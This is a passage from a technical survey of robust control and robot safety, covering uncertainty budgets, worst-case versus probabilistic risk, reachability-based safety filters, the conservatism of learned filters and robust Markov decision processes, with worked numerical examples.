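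According to Dahleh and colleagues, the best choice of units gives the exact value of μ for up to three separate perturbations. With four or more, the bound may be too high, which makes the analysis conservative. The analysis can also be conservative when the unknown is a fixed number, such as the robot's mass. An engineer can cover it with a perturbation that varies with the signal's frequency, but the set of such perturbations also includes behaviour that no fixed mass could produce.

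Engineers can also use μ to assess performance by treating the performance requirement as one more perturbation. In the slides' example of HiMAT, an experimental aircraft, the controller keeps the aircraft stable under every perturbation of size up to 1. But under the worst of these perturbations, a performance measure that should not exceed 1 reaches 12.8, so the aircraft would respond far less well than specified.

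### How many parameters can be bad at once

Structure in an uncertainty set excludes impossible combinations of errors, but a designer still has to decide how many of the possible but very rare ones to include. Researchers have studied this question most directly in robust optimisation, where the task is to find the best plan that remains feasible for every value in the set.

In 1973, Allen Soyster proposed the most cautious version, in which every uncertain number takes its worst value at once. Suppose a van can carry 4,000 kg, and each parcel weighs 20 kg, give or take 2 kg. At the expected weight, 200 parcels fit. A planner who follows Soyster assumes that every parcel weighs 22 kg and loads only 181. The van can never be overloaded, but the planner leaves 19 parcels behind in case every parcel is as heavy as possible.

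Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim suggested in 2004 that the planner set a budget of uncertainty, Γ, the number of parameters that may take their worst values together. Let xⱼ be the amount of item j in the plan, aⱼ its expected weight per unit, âⱼ the largest possible error in that weight and b the capacity. The plan must satisfy

Σ aⱼxⱼ + (the largest total of âⱼxⱼ over any Γ items) ≤ b.

When Γ = 0, the planner ignores the errors, and when Γ equals the number of items, the result is Soyster's plan. If the original problem is a linear program, the robust version is too, so standard software can solve it.

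With Γ = 40, the van can carry 196 parcels. They have an expected weight of 3,920 kg, and the remaining 80 kg is enough for 40 of them to be 2 kg too heavy. More than 40 could be too heavy, but others would probably be too light. Bertsimas and Sim proved that if the n errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability of breaking the limit is at most

exp(−Γ²/(2n)).

For the van, this bound is about 1.7 percent. It holds for any distribution of that kind, so the true probability is often much lower. If each parcel is equally likely to be exactly 2 kg too heavy or 2 kg too light, the probability is about 0.2 percent.

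Bertsimas and Sim called the value lost to such precautions the price of robustness. In one test, they filled a container with a capacity of 4,000 from 200 items whose weights could each be off by 10 percent. The best selection was worth 5,592 without protection and 5,283 under Soyster's rule, a loss of 5.5 percent. With Γ at about 37, it was worth 5,506, a loss of 1.5 percent, and a tighter version of their bound limited the probability of overloading to 0.57 percent. Most of the loss under Soyster's rule therefore came from protecting against very improbable combinations of weight errors.

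This saving depends on the errors being independent. If one faulty scale weighed all 196 parcels, every parcel could be 2 kg heavier than the scale shows, for a total of 4,312 kg. If the scale is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, the van is overloaded half the time rather than 1.7 percent. A hostile sender who knew the loading plan could also make every parcel heavy. Soyster's plan keeps the van within its limit in both cases, so leaving out 19 parcels is wasteful only if the planner has good reason to rule out common causes of error and deliberate attacks.

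### When the guaranteed controller fails more often

Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, argue that a designer who accepts a small chance of failure inside the uncertainty set often takes less risk than one who requires a worst-case guarantee. The guarantee covers only the set, and a controller that never fails inside it may fail often outside.

They begin by showing that a bounded uncertainty set always leaves out some values that matter. In the usual linear model of a liquid tank, one parameter varies with the height of the liquid and grows without limit as the tank empties, so no bounded range covers every height. They also prove that if a linear controller stabilises a linear system for a bounded range of parameters, some values outside that range make the system unstable. For example, if q falls to zero in the balancing robot, the motor has no effect,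 and no finite gain can keep a robot with a positive p upright.

The main example uses the same equation as the robot, dy/dt = py + qu, with two controllers. Controller B is a constant gain of 2, so its loop is stable if p < 2q. Controller A reacts to a running record of the deviation in which older values fade at a rate of 10. Its loop is stable if p < 10 and p < 3q. The condition p < 10 is needed because no correction based on this record, however strong, can stabilize a deviation that grows faster than the record fades.

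The expected values are p = −10 and q = 20, and the designer allows each to be off by up to 17, which gives a box with p from −27 to 7 and q from 3 to 37. Controller A meets the worst-case standard because it is stable everywhere in the box, since p is at most 7 and 3q is at least 9. Controller B is stable on 99.98 percent of the box but does not meet the standard, because it fails in one corner, for instance at p = 6.8 and q = 3.1.

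Chen and colleagues then assumed that p and q are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 10 and 5. They calculated the probability that each controller gives an unstable loop, and repeated the comparison with other numbers.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that p and q lie in the box | 91% | 99% |
| Share of the box where A is stable | 100% | 100% |
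| Share of the box where B is stable | 99.98% | 99.56% |
| Probability that A fails | 0.023 | 0.0062 |
| Probability that B fails | 0.0002 | 0.0000003 |
| A's risk divided by B's | 112 | about 22,000 |

The total risk of any controller is

P(failure) = P(failure inside the box) + P(failure outside the box).

For A the first term is zero, so in the first case its entire risk of 0.023 comes from the 9 percent of cases outside the box. It fails in about a quarter of these, nearly always because p exceeds 10. The corner of the box where B fails, which disqualified it under the worst-case standard, has a probability of less than one in a million and so adds almost nothing to B's risk. Nearly all of B's risk also comes from outside the box, but B fails in only about one in 440 of those cases, because it can handle a p of 30 as long as q is above 15.

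The proof about A was correct, but it showed only that the probability of failure was at most 9 percent, the probability of being outside the box. The same inequality applies to assumptions in synthesis, where a guarantee is no more certain than the assumption behind it.

A companion paper, Chen, Zhou and Aravena's *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (2006), shows how the usual way of ranking controllers can hide this. Engineers often compare robustness margins, the size of the largest box on which each controller is guaranteed to work. In the second case, controller A has a margin of 49.6 and B has a margin of 46.4, which favours A. The paper instead plots the share of the box on which each controller is stable as the box grows. By the paper's formulas, when each parameter can be off by 100, B is stable on about 76 percent of the box and A on about 56 percent. *Sample Reuse Techniques of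 Randomized Algorithms for Control under Uncertainty* (Chen, Aravena and Zhou, 2018) adds that a large margin is especially misleading when the box covers little of the probability and the controller's reliability drops quickly beyond it.

### Other distributions, controllers and boxes

The figures of 112 and 22,000 depend on p and q being normally distributed. If p and q were instead spread evenly over the box, A would never fail and B would fail 0.02 percent of the time. A also does better against an opponent who can choose any values inside the box but none outside, because the opponent would choose the corner where B fails. Designers often use worst-case methods because they don't know the distribution, and the companion paper concedes that they generally don't know how much probability a box of a given size covers. Without that knowledge, they can't calculate either controller's risk.

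The result also depends on the choice of A. A constant gain of 3 gives a stable loop if p < 3q, which holds everywhere in the first case's box, so this controller has the same worst-case guarantee as A. Under the normal distributions, its probability of failure is about 0.00005, a quarter of B's and less than a four-hundredth of A's. The designer could therefore have met the guarantee without accepting A's poor behaviour outside the box, but the worst-case standard gives no reason to prefer this controller to A, since it treats all controllers that pass as equally safe.

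The example shows that a worst-case design isn't always safer than one that accepts some risk. It doesn't show that accepting risk is safer in general, or how often real designs resemble design A. Because their example is simple, Chen and colleagues infer that the problem is likely in complicated systems too, but they examined only this one type of system. Their argument is strongest where a designer chose the uncertainty set for convenience and never checked what happens just outside it.

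The shape of the box also matched the assumed distributions poorly. It allowed an error of 17 in both parameters, which is 3.4 standard deviations for q but only 1.7 for p, and A's weakness is a large p. Suppose the designer had allowed three standard deviations for each, so that p runs from −40 to 20 and q from 5 to 35. This box covers 99.5 percent of the probability. Controller A fails the worst-case test on it because p can exceed 10. A constant gain of 5 passes because 5q is at least 25, and its probability of failure is about 0.00002, a tenth of B's.

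## Robots among people and the actions they refuse

When a robot moves among people, the uncertainty set contains the movements they might make, and it grows the further ahead the robot plans. The robot can see where a pedestrian is now, but in three seconds the pedestrian could be in many places. A planner that tries to avoid all of them may find no path.

### Everywhere a person could be

A forward reachable set contains every position a person could occupy at a given future time. For a pedestrian who can turn instantly and walk at up to v metres per second, the set after t seconds is a disc of radius vt and area π(vt)². Suppose ten people with a top speed of 1.5 m/s are standing in a square 20 m across. After one second, their discs cover at most 71 of its 400 m². After three seconds, the discs have a combined area of 636 m², so they may cover the whole square even though they overlap.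 A robot that has to plan a three-second path outside all the discs may then have nowhere to go, even if all ten people stay where they are.

Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* that this method is too cautious because it fixes the robot's whole path in advance, ignoring that the robot will see where people go and can adjust. Engineers therefore usually look only a short time ahead and recompute the sets often. But a path that is safe for one second can end where a collision in the next second is unavoidable.

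Another remedy is to leave out unlikely movements. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, studied a robot that expected a person to walk to one of two goals, but the person walked straight between them. A predictor based on Bayes' rule gave the positions in between too little probability, and the simulated robot collided with the person. Planning around the full forward set would have prevented the collision but made the robot's route less efficient.

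Bansal and colleagues' method drops every action whose probability is below a threshold δ and treats the rest as equally possible. Walking straight ahead stayed above the threshold, so the robot kept clear, as it also did in a test with a real person. The method protects the robot only if everything the person might actually do is above the threshold under the robot's current beliefs. Raising δ gives the robot more room to move but makes this condition less likely to hold.

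### The freezing robot

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, described what they called the freezing robot problem. Once a robot's surroundings are complex enough, its planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. They argued that the problem has little to do with prediction or its uncertainty, because a planner given everyone's exact path could still freeze if it had no model of how people and robots make room for each other. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), however, includes growing uncertainty about where people will go among the causes.

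Suppose two people, each 0.5 m wide, walk side by side towards a robot along a passage 2 m wide. If they are evenly spaced, the three gaps are about 0.33 m each, and a robot 0.6 m wide is too wide for any of them. Even with a perfect prediction that both will walk straight on, the robot has no path. But if the two people move together to one side, as they would for another pedestrian, they open a gap of 1 m.

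Interaction-aware planners predict the movements of the robot and the people jointly, so they can find such a path. Trautman (2013) concluded in the thesis *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a model of cooperation is critical. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tested this kind of planner in an experiment with 488 completed runs through dense crowds. Like assume-guarantee specifications, the planner relies on an assumption about the environment, but here the assumption is part of a statistical model. If the two people in the passage are looking at their phones and don't move aside, the robot still has to stop.

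Robots can also avoid the places where they would freeze. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel et al., 2020) predicts pedestrians' paths, marks the zone where the robot could get stuck or be in people's way, and steers the robot around it. In difficult scenarios, this reduced how often the robot froze by more than 80 percent compared with earlier methods.

### States from which a person can force a collision

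A backward reachable set contains the states from which a worst-case person can force a collision whatever the robot does. Engineers find it by starting from the collisions and working backwards in time, much as a synthesis tool finds the states from which the environment can force a violation. The robot has to stay out of this set but may enter any other state.

The calculation uses the safety Bellman equation. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the version for a robot that is alone:

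V(s) = min { ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

Here ℓ(s) is the safety margin in state s, for instance the distance to the nearest obstacle, and f(s, a) is the state that follows when the robot takes action a. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have from s onwards if it always acts as safely as possible. If a person also chooses a move b at each step, the equation becomes

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), maxₐ min_b V(f(s, a, b)) }.

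The backward reachable set consists of the states where V is zero or negative. One way to compute V is to start with V = ℓ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until V stops changing.

Suppose a robot and a person face each other in a long corridor, d metres apart, and let ℓ = d. Each second, the robot can back away and the person can advance by up to 1 m each. The robot can retreat as fast as the person can advance, so V(d) = d and every positive distance is safe. The robot may stand 3 m from the person indefinitely, because it can back away when the person approaches. With forward sets, it could not plan to stand there for three seconds, because the person could reach that spot by then.

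If the person can advance 2 m per second, each round of the calculation lowers V by another metre, and no distance is safe in the long run. An engineer can stop after five rounds, which gives V(d) = d − 5 and guarantees a robot that starts more than 5 m away five seconds without a collision. The same restriction applies to cars. Leung and colleagues can compute a set for unlimited time because they assume that the human-driven car is no faster or more powerful than the robot car, and they advise using a limited time when that assumption is false.

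Backward sets leave a robot more room because they account for its ability to react, but they still treat the person as an opponent. In a dense crowd, someone is always within a step of the robot, and a worst-case person that close can nearly always force contact.

### Swapping lanes with a careless driver

A safety filter checks each action another controller proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. Leung and colleagues built one for a full-size experimental car and tested it in traffic weaving, where two cars start side by side and must swap lanes within a short distance. The cars travelled at about 8 m/s. For safety, the other car was virtual, and a person steered it with a joystick, sometimes straight into the robot car's path. Computing V for the two cars took about 70 hours, but during the drive the filter only had to look up the stored values.

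The tests compared three controllers. One followed the planned path without a filter. Another switched to the strongest evasive action whenever V fell to 0.05. The third also intervened at 0.05, but it only excluded actions that would let V fall further under the other driver's worst reply, and then followed the plan as closely as the remaining actions allowed. The switching controller often braked hard and swerved far out of its lane. The third controller was almost as safe, and almost as smooth as the one without a filter.

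Even so, V fell below zero with all three controllers, in one case from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. A value of −0.3 means that if the other driver had tried to collide and the robot had done its best to escape, the cars would have overlapped by 30 cm. In theory, neither filter should have allowed this. Leung and colleagues attribute it to the model, which assumed that the robot car could turn its wheels instantly, although going from full left to full right takes about two seconds. The model was also too pessimistic about the human driver's car, which it assumed could change direction more abruptly than a real car can.

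A larger safety buffer would not have solved the problem. The two cars start with V at about 0.5, so a buffer above 0.5 would stop the robot car from swapping lanes even if the other driver is careful. Even with the small buffer, the other car could make the robot swerve by driving slightly off centre in its own lane. Leung and colleagues conclude that absolute safety on a crowded road may not be realistic, and suggest using V to make unavoidable collisions less severe, for example by preferring lower speeds.

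### Reasonably foreseeable motion

Human drivers can share crowded roads because they disregard most of what other drivers could physically do. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, turned this into a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They argued that no car can avoid every possible collision, because surrounding cars on a motorway could box it in and hit it. RSS instead requires that the car never cause a collision, given limits on what others can reasonably be expected to do.

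The best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The rear car travels at speed vᵣ and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to B. The rear car may keep accelerating at up to a during its response time ρ, and must then brake at b or harder. If the distance is at least d, the rear car stops in time.

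Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car must stay at least 40.4 m behind. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would disappear and the distance would be 65.4 m. If instead the rear car were also required to brake at 8 m/s², 12.8 m would be enough. The required distance therefore depends mostly on the limits on both cars' behaviour.

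IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, applies the same idea more generally. For common traffic situations, it lists the assumptions a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard they may brake and how long they may take to react. The assumptions must cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour, but the standard doesn't prescribe numerical values for them.

This makes normal driving possible, but the guarantee no longer covers behaviour outside the limits. A car that runs into a stationary lorry stops much faster than brakes allow, so an RSS-compliant car behind may hit it. The rear car would not be responsible under RSS, but its passengers could still be hurt. Developers and regulators therefore have to decide how rare a movement must be before a car may ignore it.

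### Safe actions that a filter has to refuse

A filter can also be too cautious because it can't distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones. Engineers increasingly build filters on world models, neural networks that learn from camera images to predict the results of a robot's actions. Nakamura and colleagues used such a filter to keep a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag, a failure that is hard to describe as a distance. A world model compresses each observation into a list of numbers called the latent. If a safe and an unsafe situation produce the same latent, a filter that uses only the latent must treat them alike.

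Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, calculate what this costs. They group recorded actions into cells, so that each cell contains similar latents and similar actions. Let aⱼ be the number of safe actions in cell j and bⱼ the number of hazards, meaning actions that led to a failure. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard:

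D₀ = (sum of aⱼ over the cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells).

If a filter must accept or refuse each cell as a whole, and it accepts no recorded hazard, then it must refuse every cell that contains one. It therefore refuses at least a share D₀ of the safe actions, and exactly D₀ if it accepts all the other cells. For example, suppose one cell contains 60 safe actions and no hazards, another contains 30 safe actions and one hazard, and a third contains 10 safe actions and 20 hazards. The overlap D₀ is 40 percent, and 30 of the 40 refused safe actions are refused because of the single hazard in the second cell.

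Mootz and colleagues measured the overlap in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal past a block that is visible only in the camera images. When the filter used the planner's own latent, the overlap was 96 to 97 percent. Training the world model to also predict safety lowered it only to 94 to 96 percent, while a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels lowered it to 44 to 46 percent. These figures depend on cell size, and doubling the number of cells for the latent lowered the overlap to 84 to 86 percent for the planner's latent and 37 percent for the separate encoder.

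The lower bound doesn't apply to trained classifiers, which can make different decisions within a cell. The filters that Mootz and colleagues ran were trained classifiers, and they refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap would suggest. However, no classifier can distinguish two situations with identical latents.

### Conformal calibration and the price of fewer misses

To compare filters fairly, Mootz and colleagues set each one to miss the same share of hazards. They used conformal calibration, a method that turns any danger score into a filter with a known miss rate. The threshold τ is the k-th lowest score among n hazards not used in training, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down and δ is the miss rate the designer will accept. The filter refuses every action that scores τ or more.

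If a new hazard comes from the same source as the n old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. So the chance that the score falls below τ is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ. In the maze, n was 598 and δ was 2 percent, so the threshold was the 11th lowest score and the bound was 11/599, or about 1.8 percent. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but the filter then typically refuses more safe actions.

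The planner then ran with each filter. When a filter refused an action, the ball braked. An episode ended when the ball reached the goal, at the first contact, or after 60 actions. The first two columns cover the 109 episodes in which the ball could reach the goal, and the last two cover all 150.

| Filter at a 2% miss level | Goal reached | Stopped short | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
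| None | 0.72 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Planner's latent | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Latent trained jointly on safety | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Full state | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0 |

The filters on the first two latents prevented nearly all contacts, but largely by stopping the ball, and they roughly halved the share of goals reached. The filter with the separate encoder also prevented most contacts and did not reduce the share of goals reached. However, the ball hit a wall in 6 percent of its episodes, more often than with the other filters.

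Stricter miss levels made every filter more cautious. The following table gives the percentage of safe actions that each filter refused on recorded data.

| Miss level | Full state | Planner's latent | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 60.0 | 66.8 | 28.0 |
| 2% | 25.9 | 30.2 | 16.1 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

About 17 percent of the recorded actions were hazards. Out of 1,000 recorded actions, the full-state filter would therefore accept about three hazards and refuse about 215 safe actions at the 2 percent level. At the 0.2 percent level, it would accept fewer than one hazard but refuse about 500 safe actions. At this stricter level, the filter would refuse nearly 100 more safe actions for each additional hazard it catches.

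Classifier errors, as well as missing information, can make a filter refuse safe actions. The full-state filter receives the positions and speed that determine whether an action is safe, so it refuses safe actions only because its trained classifier makes errors. Such errors also explain how the filter with the separate encoder could refuse fewer safe actions than the full-state filter, even though it has to work from images.

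The 2 percent guarantee is an average over all hazards, so the miss rate for one kind can be much higher. The filter on the planner's latent met the guarantee overall but accepted 15.3 percent of the hazards that the block caused, compared with 2.9 percent for the separate encoder. Mootz and colleagues confirmed the reason with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent made the same decision in both scenes of every pair.

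The guarantee also requires new hazards to resemble those used for calibration. The calibration hazards came from random actions, but a planner chooses its actions deliberately, so the proof doesn't cover the runs with the planner. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports another gap. The user shows the robot a picture of a situation to avoid, and calibration determines how similar a scene must be to the picture to count as a failure. The filter then applies this threshold to a learned estimate of V. The calibration did not test that estimate, and the paper assumes that its errors are small.

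### A limit on needless interventions

Conformal calibration limits how many hazardous actions a filter accepts, but not how many safe ones it refuses. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) prove a limit on those refusals in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*. Their filter predicts the state after the proposed action and draws N random continuations from there. If at least one is safe, the filter accepts the action and stores that continuation as a backup. Otherwise, it follows the backup it stored earlier.

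Park and colleagues prove that if

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1),

then whenever the filter intervenes, the share of safe continuations in the sampling distribution is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this requires 757 samples. The idea is that if more than a tenth of continuations were safe, 757 draws would almost certainly include one.

But a robot can freeze even with a provable limit on its caution, because the guarantee limits only the share of safe continuations among those its filter tends to draw. In one test, a robot had to pass between obstacles. It got stuck and never reached the goal when its filter drew samples around a single typical continuation, but it got through when the filter spread its samples over several groups of continuations. The guarantee holds for both filters.

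Park and colleagues also tested their filter at a simulated junction without traffic lights, in 100 cases each with three, four and five vehicles. Without the filter, a learned controller caused collisions in 4, 12 and 15 cases respectively. The filter prevented all of these collisions, but it intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases. With five vehicles, at least 23 of those 38 cases would have ended without a collision.

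### What the robot does after a refusal

A filter that refuses an action has to replace it with another. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares four such replacements on a simulated robot arm that carries objects past a charged battery. A metal object that comes close to both terminals could cause a short circuit, so the filter refuses any movement that would bring the object within 20 mm of both. Each row covers up to 192 episodes.

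| Fallback | Task completed | Came too close | Steps refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.448 | 0.269 | – |
| Hold still | 0.146 | 0.036 | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 0.427 | 0.016 | 2.0% |
| Smallest correction | 0.469 | 0.141 | 1.7% |
| First safe action in a list | 0.500 | 0.219 | 3.5% |

Retreating kept nearly all of the task success and was the least dangerous. Holding still lost about two thirds of the task success and was no safer than retreating. This is probably because an arm that holds still stays next to the forbidden region, where its controller keeps proposing the same movement and the filter keeps refusing it, as the number of refused steps suggests. The smallest correction and the list, which is ordered by similarity to the original action, kept the arm moving along the edge of the forbidden region, where small errors took it inside.

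The fallback mattered more than the rule for refusing. Three different rules gave nearly the same balance of success and danger once Cao, Song and colleagues had tuned the safety distance for each. They tested only one kind of task, with no people present, and did not prove that retreating is safe; a robot that backs away from one person may back into another.

Robots that share a space may have no safe fallback that each can choose independently. Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025) found in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* that a filter assuming the worst action from every other robot may leave a robot with no permitted action. Their robots then stay close to a joint policy already known to be safe. They divide the permitted deviation evenly, so other things being equal, each robot in a group of ten may deviate only a fifth as far as each robot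 in a pair.

Braking is the usual fallback for a single robot, but it needs its own safety argument. Park and colleagues require that the filter look further ahead than the robot's stopping time and that the robot can remain safely where it stops. The second condition was easy to meet in the maze because only the ball moved. Mootz and colleagues checked 2,500 simulated stops and found no later contact. On a road, this condition can fail. Leung and colleagues calculated that a car is in the unsafe region when a faster car is close behind it. Stopping there would increase the danger.

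A delivery robot that stops halfway across a street is in the same position. If the street is 8 m wide and the robot moves at 1.5 m/s, crossing takes 5.3 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 74 m in that time. The filter therefore has to apply its check at the kerb, where stopping is still safe. It can let the robot start only if the road is clear for at least that distance, or if the designer assumes that drivers will brake.

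## Robust reinforcement learning and the strength of its adversary

A delivery robot's designer rarely knows exactly how likely the robot is to slip on a wet floor or get stuck at a kerb. A robust MDP allows for this by planning for the worst transition probabilities in an uncertainty set. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 how to solve such problems when the adversary may choose the probabilities for each state and action independently. The value V(s) of a state then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

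V(s) = maxₐ min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible distributions over the next state s′ after action a in state s. The agent picks the best action, assuming the adversary then picks the worst distribution in 𝒫(s, a). To solve the equation, a program starts with any guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce it to under 1 percent of its original size.

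Researchers call an uncertainty set of this kind (s, a)-rectangular because it combines separate sets as a rectangle combines two intervals. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary still chooses separately in each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

The difference can determine whether a guarantee is useful. At the fork described earlier, one action leads to the good state and the other to the bad one. The table shows what an agent can guarantee there with γ = 0.9, depending on what the adversary may choose.

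| The adversary chooses | Best guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| Which action is the good one, permanently | 4.29 |
| A probability p that the first action is good, with 1 − p for the other | 2.37 |
| A separate probability for each action | 0 |

In the first row, the agent tries one action and learns which is good. In the second, the adversary sets p to one half, so there is nothing to learn. In the third, the adversary makes both actions lead to the bad state. A designer who knows that one action works but uses an (s, a)-rectangular set discards that knowledge, and every policy then has a worst-case return of zero.

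Grand-Clément shows that when a rectangular set is also convex and closed, an optimal policy needs no memory. A robot that has crossed a patch of floor a thousand times without slipping therefore still plans for the highest slip probability in the set. The standard robust MDP has no rule for narrowing the set in response to evidence, unlike the infra-Bayesian agents described earlier.

### Ten cells of wet floor

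Suppose a robot has to cross ten cells of floor. It slips with probability 0.01 on a dry cell and 0.10 on a wet one, and a single slip ends the attempt. The designer doesn't know which cells are wet.

| Assumption | Worst-case chance of crossing |
|---|---|
| All cells are dry | 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 |
| At most two cells are wet | 0.99⁸ × 0.90² ≈ 0.75 |
| Any number of cells may be wet | 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 |

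A rectangular set corresponds to the last row, because the adversary can make each cell wet no matter how many others it has made wet. If the robot could take a detour that succeeds 60 percent of the time, a planner with a rectangular set would choose the detour, while a planner that allowed for two wet cells would send the robot across the floor.

If each cell is wet with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the robot crosses successfully about 83 percent of the time. All ten cells are wet in one case out of ten billion, so the detour would be a mistake. But more than two cells are wet in about 7 percent of cases, and 0.75 doesn't cover those. If a burst pipe would wet the whole floor at once, 0.35 is a realistic worst case and the limit of two wet cells is unjustified.

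The limit works like the budget of uncertainty in robust optimisation, except that the planner has to keep track of it over time. Let V(n, k) be the worst-case chance of success with n cells left to cross, of which up to k may be wet. Then V(0, k) = 1 and, for k of at least 1,

V(n, k) = min {0.99 V(n − 1, k), 0.90 V(n − 1, k − 1)}.

Grand-Clément describes a general version of this model, known as "lightning does not strike twice". The adversary may depart from the expected probabilities at most k times in a run, and the agent always knows how many departures have occurred. This is a strong assumption, because a robot that slips knows that it slipped but not whether the chance of slipping was 1 percent or 10 percent.

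Another option is to limit the total size of the errors across all states, as Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) do in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Their adversary divides this total among the states and actions, then solves a rectangular problem within each share. On the wet floor, suppose the squared increases in the ten slip probabilities can sum to at most 0.09². The adversary then does the most damage by raising every slip probability by about 0.028, which leaves a 68 percent chance of crossing. The smallest rectangular set that contains all these cases lets every slip probability rise by the full 0.09, and the chance falls back to 35 percent.

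Kumar and colleagues support their approach with a geometric argument. With two uncertain numbers, the smallest square around a disc has 21 percent of its area outside the disc. With ten, more than 99.7 percent of the cube's volume lies outside the ball, much of it near corners where many errors are large at once. They conclude that rectangular sets concentrate on extremely unlikely cases. However, volume alone doesn't determine how likely those cases are. If the ten errors were independent and spread evenly over their ranges, more than 99.7 percent of actual cases would also fall outside the ball, making it far too small.

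The argument is stronger when the set comes from data. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) points out that with large samples, the smallest sets that contain the true probabilities with a given confidence are ellipsoids, which are not rectangular. The policy's guaranteed return then holds with at least that confidence, just as a guarantee in synthesis is at least as likely to hold as its assumption. Drawing a rectangular set around the ellipsoid preserves this confidence but usually lowers the guaranteed return.

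### Why designers still use rectangular sets

Coupled sets, in which the probabilities in different states depend on each other, can make even a fixed policy hard to evaluate. Grand-Clément proves this with a model in which the agent has no choices. The agent can be pictured as a robot that moves among n places and earns 1 each time it is at the depot. The adversary chooses the probability that the robot takes each road, and the probabilities for the roads out of any place must add up to 1. The states are coupled because the probabilities for the roads into any place must also add up to 1.

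Without the second condition, the adversary might be able to trap the robot far from the depot. With it, the robot takes at most n steps on average to return. Because later rewards are discounted, the adversary does best if every trip back takes exactly n steps, which is possible only if some route visits each place once and returns to the depot. Calculating the worst-case discounted reward would therefore settle whether such a route exists, which is the NP-complete Hamiltonian cycle problem. By contrast, Li and colleagues report that a near-optimal policy can be computed in polynomial time for rectangular sets described by linear and convex quadratic constraints.

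The Bellman equation also fails under coupling. Suppose a robot rides out along a street and back in a steady wind that blows either east or west. It completes a leg with probability 0.8 against the wind and 1.0 with the wind. Either way, it has one leg of each kind, so it completes the trip with probability 0.8. But the Bellman equation uses the worst wind for each leg separately, so it combines two headwinds and gives a probability of 0.64.

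The equation gives the right answer when one choice of probabilities is the worst in every state. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that among convex and closed sets, only rectangular ones have this property for all possible rewards. A designer who wants to couple the states must therefore restrict the rewards, change the state description or use another kind of algorithm.

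Li and colleagues developed such an algorithm, which approximates the worst case with an error that depends on how far the set is from being rectangular. They also combined policy evaluation and improvement in a method that comes within ε of the best policy after a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε⁴. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes about 10,000 times as many iterations. Kumar and colleagues note that the standard proof of hardness uses sets with many separate linear constraints, so it doesn't apply to their sets, which have a single overall limit. This leaves open whether a fast algorithm exists for those sets.

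### A comparison on drug doses

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, tested a compromise called r-rectangularity. They assume that a few underlying factors determine all the transition probabilities. Each factor wᵢ is itself a distribution over next states, and

P(s, a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ.

The weights u are fixed and known, and the adversary chooses each factor from its own set. The same factor can affect many states, as a patient's genetics might affect a disease at every stage.

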